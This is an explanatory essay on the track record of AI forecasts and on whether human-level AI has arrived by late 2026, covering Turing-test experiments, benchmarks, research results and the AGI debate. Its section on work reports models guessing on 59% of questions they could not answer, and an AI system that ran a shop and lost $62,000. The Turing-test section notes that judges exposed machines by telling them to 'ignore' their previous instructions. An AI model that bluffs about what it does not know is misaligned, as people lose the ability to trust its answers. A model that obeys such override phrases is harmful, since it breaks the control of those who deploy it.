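Some earlier predictions failed. In 1962, Good guessed that machines would start to improve themselves explosively in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

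The most extreme prediction of the time is probably not genuine. In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon by itself for months. Grace found Darrach listed among the experts in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison.

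After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job, so their failure to meet expectations is weak evidence about forecasts of general AI. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the MIRI collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s and the people Kruel interviewed. The record therefore contains one well-documented generation of failed forecasts, which isn't enough to work out how many years to add to a forecast from 2000.

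### Do people predict AI just before they die?

A more personal explanation for the dates began with a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She compared the year each person expected to copy their mind into a computer with the year they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two years matched for everyone. Maes didn't publish the talk or keep the data.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, of *Wired* magazine, tried to repeat the exercise for the Singularity. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, defines the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, and proposed that most hopeful predictions fall before it. He noted that 2040 was both the average predicted date for the Singularity and the year by which most baby boomers would probably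 be dead.

His evidence was that half of the forecasters he found expected the Singularity within their lifetimes, if they lived to 100. Most people would meet that condition even if they never considered their own deaths, because the typical published forecast put human-level AI only about thirty years ahead, and a 40-year-old forecaster would not turn 100 for sixty years.

Kelly's chart also misrepresents some of the forecasts. It gives 2004 for Bostrom, but that was the earliest year in which he thought the best supercomputer might match his low estimate of the brain's computing power, in a paper that argued for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. It gives 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was the early end of his range of 2005 to 2020. Because the chart appeared in 2007, both predictions wrongly appeared to have failed already.

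The mistakes weaken Kelly's own case, because the correct dates are closer to the ends of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's lives, though still decades away from them. Bostrom was 31 in 2004 and will be 60 in 2033. Yudkowsky turned 26 in 2005 and 41 in 2020.

Better data don't support the idea that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait. If everyone named the year of their own death, older people would expect much shorter waits and the correlation would be close to −1.

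The idea may still hold for technologies that would save the forecaster's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it could apply to mind uploading and the Singularity, whereas human-level AI alone wouldn't keep anyone alive. Kurzweil's forecasts are the most likely to fit this pattern. He will be 81 in 2029, the year by which he expects medicine to give diligent people back a year of life for each year that passes. He also claimed in 2009, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, when he was 76, but that prediction failed.

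### The argument over Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky's failed forecasts have had more attention than the others because by 2022 he was writing that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's record gave people no reason to trust his estimate of that risk more than the estimates of other capable people who had studied the subject for a long time.

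Garfinkel gives two clear examples of failed predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy civilisation would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 his institute expected its own AI to surpass people by 2020, and probably by 2008 or 2010, and had begun a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. A third example concerns how AI would be developed. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team to succeed through a few deep insights and little computing power, but AI has since advanced largely through huge amounts of computing power and data.

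Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and expected a full review to be more favourable. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time and has disowned what he wrote then, and that the institute had called its dates "only a guess". One defender thought 2020 was a reasonable date to pick in 2000, since chips might have improved faster and more talented people might have joined the field. The same defender read the forecast as a 70% confidence range rather than a 90% one.

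That reading would cut Yudkowsky's interval score for an arrival in 2028 from 175 to about 68, but it doesn't fit his October 2001 post, which puts the chance at 5% at each end. Another reader gave a good answer to the point about disowning, which was that a prediction stays on the record even after the person who made it gives up the belief. It would count in Yudkowsky's favour if he had visibly learned from the mistake.

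Yudkowsky had already defended his early forecasts in his 2021 essay on biological timelines. He wrote that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such forecasts, and that he had at least been plainly wrong, in a way he could notice, instead of hiding behind a very wide range. This is a fair defence of his 1999 forecast of 2020. It is a weaker defence of his 2001 forecast, which did describe a probability distribution but made it too narrow.

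Others replied that people who open up a new subject always have mixed records, and that people with clean records have often predicted nothing. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it doesn't support his dates, and only the dates matter for judging the forecasts of the early 2000s.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

It is too early to judge Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but he also made many smaller predictions that people can already check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail.

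*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. According to a post on the method, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine of the 18 people who offered to help did so, each rating the statements in a different random order. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also graded the list. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 (results reported by Slashdot).

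| Graded by | Year described | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers couldn't decide about the remainder. Kurzweil first counted 89 of his predictions as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. His second count comes from an October 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who repeats the 86% figure and explains that "essentially correct" means off by a year or two.

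Accepting predictions that were a year or two off accounts for only 12 of the 147, so most of the gap between the grades must come from how people read the predictions. One reader who compared the grades thought that Kurzweil counted a chip with several processors as several computers. Kurzweil also seemed to call a technology "common" once it was on sale, even if few people owned it.

The percentages also depend on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is one miss and one hit if the grader counts it as two predictions, but only a miss if the grader counts it as one. There is also no obvious standard for comparison, because nobody asked other people in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong judged even 30% to be much better than chance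 because many of the statements were specific, but he had no measured chance rate to compare it with.

The volunteers who graded the predictions for 2019 unanimously judged five of them false. These concerned virtual reality and three-dimensional calls, and one was that a fully convincing touch environment would surround the user. The prediction with the best grade was that a human underclass would still exist. The next best, which was more impressive for 1999, was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but databases would still record almost everything they did.

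Some readers thought that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If he is consistently ten years early, his date for human-level AI would move from 2029 to 2039. Others thought that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would turn the thirty years from 1999 to 2029 into sixty and move the date to 2059.

He expected too much of new hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, and of medicine. His software predictions were much better, according to a comment left on Armstrong's post around 2019. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had arrived close to schedule, and so had the wide use of neural networks, which few people expected in 1999. Human-level AI depends mainly on software, so the poor overall grade for 2019 is only weak evidence against his prediction for 2029.

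### Surveys from 2016 to 2023

Later surveys asked researchers about specific tasks, many of which AI has since done. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The typical researcher had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which Alexander graded as exactly right. The only result outside their 90% ranges was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

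The 2022 survey, which used the same questions with a mostly new group, was far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median answer and none came later. That count is partly an artefact, because every median in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. But this doesn't explain why eight of the nine also fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges.

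Some of the nine had happened before the survey. The AI Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, yet in 2022 the median researcher expected AI to take until 2027 to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker. Five others came with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right rather than a date, so they say a task that feels hard but possible is six years away, whichever year they are asked. That answer turned out to look wise in 2016 but not in 2022. The survey results partly fit his explanation. Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if respondents had kept the same distance. Armstrong and Sotala had found the same habit in forecasts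 of human-level AI, with a distance of about twenty years.

The wording of the question affected forecasts of human-level AI more than the year of the survey did. In 2016 researchers gave a median of 2061 when asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 when asked about machines that can do every occupation. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, the median for tasks was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the median for occupations was still 2116 in 2023. Judging whether these researchers were right requires first deciding which answer they believed.

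Professional and amateur forecasters also find AI hard to predict. Alexander reports a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat the rule on both sets, but their advantage was only about 70% as large on the AI questions, which may simply have been harder.

The largest known error in either survey was about mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. AI systems had met that standard by the autumn of 2026, with results such as the proof that VP ≠ VNP, so the forecasts were forty and eleven years too late. By contrast, the failed forecasts from the mailing lists of 2001 had all been too early.

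## Has human-level AI arrived by the end of 2026?

By most of the standards forecasters used, human-level AI hasn't arrived. AI can pass for a person in a short conversation, and it has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody has shown that a machine can do most people's jobs, or that a robot has an ordinary person's physical skill. Forecasters meant different things by human-level AI, so each standard has to be judged separately.

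| Standard | Who used it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person in a short chat | Turing, in 1950 | Met |
| Passing for a person for an hour or more | Kurzweil, the AGI-09 survey | Not met, for lack of a test |
| Doing most jobs as well as a typical person | Müller and Bostrom's survey | Not met |
| Doing research | Kruel's poll, the AGI-09 survey | Partly met |
| Physical skill | Moravec | Not met |
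| Learning unfamiliar tasks | Hall | Partly met |

### Conversation

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the person competing against the machine. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes before deciding which one was with the person.

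In 1,023 games, some of them with weaker systems, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. A machine that judges can't tell from a person should win about half its games, so both models passed. Random guessing would also produce a win rate of about half, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to rule it out. ELIZA won only 23% of its games, which shows that the judges could usually spot a weak machine.

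A machine can seem more human than real people do. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each conversation with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can match their idea of how people talk better than a real person does.

To do this well, the models needed detailed instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that role, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, so the machine would have to win just 30% of the time. Both models reached 30% overall without the role, though not against the undergraduates, who were better judges.

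Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. LLaMa again won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

These results are weak evidence of ability across the full range of intellectual work. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a player was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. LLaMa-3.1, a 2024 model, passed at both game lengths even though it could not do most intellectual jobs.

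### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

Kurzweil is still waiting for a machine to pass a much harder test. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human.

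The computer must also rank well against the people. Each judge orders the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Even a perfect imitation would often fail this condition. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it in an average of 36 out of 64 trials, or 56%. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules include no method for combining their results.

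A copy of the bet's web page from April 2026 shows no winner. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029, but he has to find the money for it. Barnett's Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), stood at 85% in October 2025, so forecasters there thought Kurzweil would probably win.

Kapor took the other side, arguing that machines cannot have human experiences because they have no bodies or feelings. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, he adds that people never write down most of what they learn from experience, so a machine can't get it from books. Jones and Bergen's results count against this, since asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to expose a machine, probably because the models had learned from a great deal of text about them.

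Kapor was thinking of a smart judge determined to expose the machine, but Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts or reward judges for being right. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its previous instructions. A trained judge with two hours would have time to try many such tricks.

Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks would get a machine through a "properly designed" test without full human-level intelligence. Either the short tests were not properly designed, or he was wrong about what passing requires. In both cases, passing a five- or fifteen-minute test doesn't fulfil his forecast for 2029.

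### Work

No published test covers most human jobs, the standard in Müller and Bostrom's survey. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of tasks from 44 mostly desk-based occupations, but EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the company gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September.

Astra's results on other tests of practical work are mixed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which organises the AGI conferences, lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of using ordinary computer programs), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra therefore often fails when it has to carry out a task rather than answer a question. An average employee might do worse on some of these tasks, so the scores don't establish whether Astra matches a typical person.

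A job also requires reliability. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) that the longest task AI can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. These figures may describe an older model, since METR had already measured 3.1 hours at 80% for the Mythos preview in May. A tenfold drop would still be a serious problem for an employer, because an employee who fails one task in five needs close supervision.

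Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers too, so this anecdote suggests poor judgement but doesn't measure it.

Most jobs also require people to recognise and admit when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figure in late October was 4%. Not all AI models have this fault, then, but an employer can't yet count on getting Astra's skills and Argon's caution in one system.

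Employment figures don't show conclusively whether human-level AI has arrived. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely to take on staff. Huxiu also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so employment could stay high after machines become able to do most jobs. It could also fall in a few occupations long before that.

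AI does not meet the standard, partly because most professions include work away from a screen. For jobs done entirely at a computer, it would be fairer to say that AI partly meets it.

### Research

In mathematics, AI has passed the level of most human researchers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. A 16-year-old pupil solved some combinatorial problems with an AI system she ran from her laptop. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society, OpenAI says an unreleased model produced the proposed proof and that the company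 then used Astra to formalise and check it.

The AGI-09 respondents had given a median date of 2045 for science worthy of a Nobel prize. There is no Nobel prize for mathematics, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely meets an equivalent standard. The natural sciences are further behind. VentureBeat's list includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity, but physicists need observations, not just a computer check, to confirm a theory.

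According to VentureBeat, human researchers also still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the machines' results. This is a good reason not to claim that AI can do all of a senior researcher's job, but a weaker reason to deny that it does research at a human level, since many doctoral students also get their problem and first approach from a supervisor.

The AI companies have tried to measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that when researchers gave its agents such tasks in October,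 the agents completed 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March.

Anthropic's percentage is a share of all the company's research and development, whereas OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over to an AI. Researchers probably don't hand over tasks they expect an AI to fail, so the success rate across all tasks of that length is likely to be lower than 46%.

OpenAI's average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Although AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models for users, compared with 79% at monitoring training runs. Both are routine engineering at an AI company, and a person who was good at one would probably succeed at more than a quarter of the tasks in the other.

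### Physical skill

Moravec's forecasts were about robots, so they covered moving and handling things as well as thinking. He had observed in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on reasoning tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The results of 2026 fit that observation well, since the most impressive are in pure mathematics.

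None of Astra's results involve a robot. AGI Society lists older proposals that would require one, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The best evidence that machines can match people at a physical skill comes from driving. Waymo, a driverless-car company, reports that its cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. But a driverless car is built for one job, and Moravec expected a general-purpose robot that could learn many. No robot has shown an ordinary person's range of skills. This doesn't refute his forecast, because his date for robots with human-level minds is 2040, fourteen years away.

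People who define human-level AI by intellectual work can leave this standard out, but those who use Müller and Bostrom's definition can't, because it covers human jobs, including nursing, building, cooking and cleaning.

### Learning new tasks

Hall thought the key step towards AI would be a program that learns and extends itself. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests part of this. It puts a system into a small puzzle game without explaining the rules or the goal, which the system has to work out by trying things. At the launch, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%.

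Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A second arrangement, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
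|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The last two scores on the standard harness come from posts by Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that one setting retained the model's reasoning and the other compacted its record of the game when the record grew long. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

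OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, raised Astra's score by 37 points to 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for this result. The higher score is still the fairer comparison with people, because preserving a model's reasoning gives it no information about the puzzles, and people playing such a game also remember why they made their last move. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models, because every model is tested the same way.

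On either score, AI went from failing almost all of the test to solving most of it within six months. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The ability isn't limited to the largest companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

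ARC Prize warns that a perfect score would not prove that AGI exists. The games are short and visually simple, whereas a new employee learns a job over months and builds on what they learned the week before. Huxiu notes that Astra invented its own notation to keep track of unfamiliar games but did not retain it afterwards, so it could not build on it in later tasks. AI now learns small new tasks about as well as people do, but nobody has shown that it can keep learning this way throughout a career.

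### The argument that it is already here

The best-known argument that human-level AI already exists came before most of these results. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes in the journal *Nature*. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (One of them is the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test study.)

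They begin by assuming that people have general intelligence, but in different degrees, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine match the best person in every field. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they conclude that with fair comparisons, and without a bias towards human ways of thinking, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They also criticise sceptics who respond to each success by predicting that AI will fail at something slightly harder, a response they regard as dogma rather than a scientific theory.

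That is a fair criticism of anyone who changes the standard after seeing the results, but it doesn't apply to standards that forecasters chose long ago. AI still doesn't meet the standard Müller and Bostrom chose in 2012, when nobody could have designed it to exclude the models of 2026.

Some critics object to comparing the outputs of language models and humans. Engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting text, whereas nobody fully understands how a human mind works. These critics think it is a mistake to treat the two as equally mysterious and compare only their outputs. The objection may matter for whether machines think, but it has little bearing on the forecasts, nearly all of which were about what machines would be able to do.

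*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, objects that Chen and colleagues conflate "general intelligence" with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). If general intelligence comes in degrees, a machine could have some of it and still fall short of AGI because it does much worse than most people in many jobs.

In September the leaders of two companies went further. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed his audience to "the AGI era", and he told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of Nvidia said again that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both lead companies that benefit when people believe AI is this capable. Huxiu reports that when a journalist asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement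 with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept.

### The argument that it is not

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, written the day after Astra's launch, Bauschard (2026) calls the model "proto-AGI". He accepts that it is a major advance in using computers, learning quickly and reasoning for a long time, but says it lacks open-ended invention and reliable ability across the whole of real life, and does not outperform people at most economically valuable work. The autumn's mathematical results make the objection about invention much less convincing, but the other two still hold.

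Legg has long expected roughly human-level AI in the 2020s, so his view that it is too early to declare AGI is harder to dismiss as habitual scepticism.

Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived doesn't show that it hasn't, because people who accept all the same test results can still disagree about what counts as AGI. Huxiu makes the more general argument that a machine that had really reached AGI would leave nothing to argue about, but Huxiu itself counts four incompatible standards. OpenAI looks at economic value, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet at how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind at a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic at how much AI speeds up research. A machine could meet one of these standards years before it met the others.

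AGI Society raises the better objection that the strongest results come from different systems. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a model other than Astra, so it can't show that Astra is AGI. If human-level AI means a single machine that matches a person, the achievements of several can't be added together. An employer might not care, since a group of models that did a job well together would be just as useful.

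### Facts and definitions

One way to sort these disagreements is by whether they would remain if everyone had seen the same results. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) illustrates this with the Turing test. Some people deny that language models have passed it. That was once mainly a dispute about facts, but since Jones and Bergen's experiments it has mostly been about how long and strict the test should be. Others accept that the models have passed but deny that passing shows intelligence, and more tests of the same kind would not change their minds.

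Several of the remaining questions are factual. Nobody knows whether a current model could fool careful judges for two hours, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, could find out by holding a session. Nobody has shown whether one system could do an ordinary office job for months, or keep improving at it. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a test in which a judge gives a machine or a skilled person several days of work at a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine would pass if it did the work as well as the person. This would test work and learning together, and would be much closer than a five-minute chat to what most forecasters meant.

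Other questions are about the definition and can't be answered by experiment, such as whether physical work counts, whether several systems can qualify together, and whether the standard is the typical person or the best expert. AI is far better than the typical person at mathematics but, judging by the shop in San Francisco, may be worse than a competent manager at ordinary business, so an average of the two would not describe either ability.

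Reliability involves both kinds of question. Both sides can accept METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success, but they would have to decide how often a machine can fail and still count as human-level. To decide that, they would need to know how often people fail at the same tasks.
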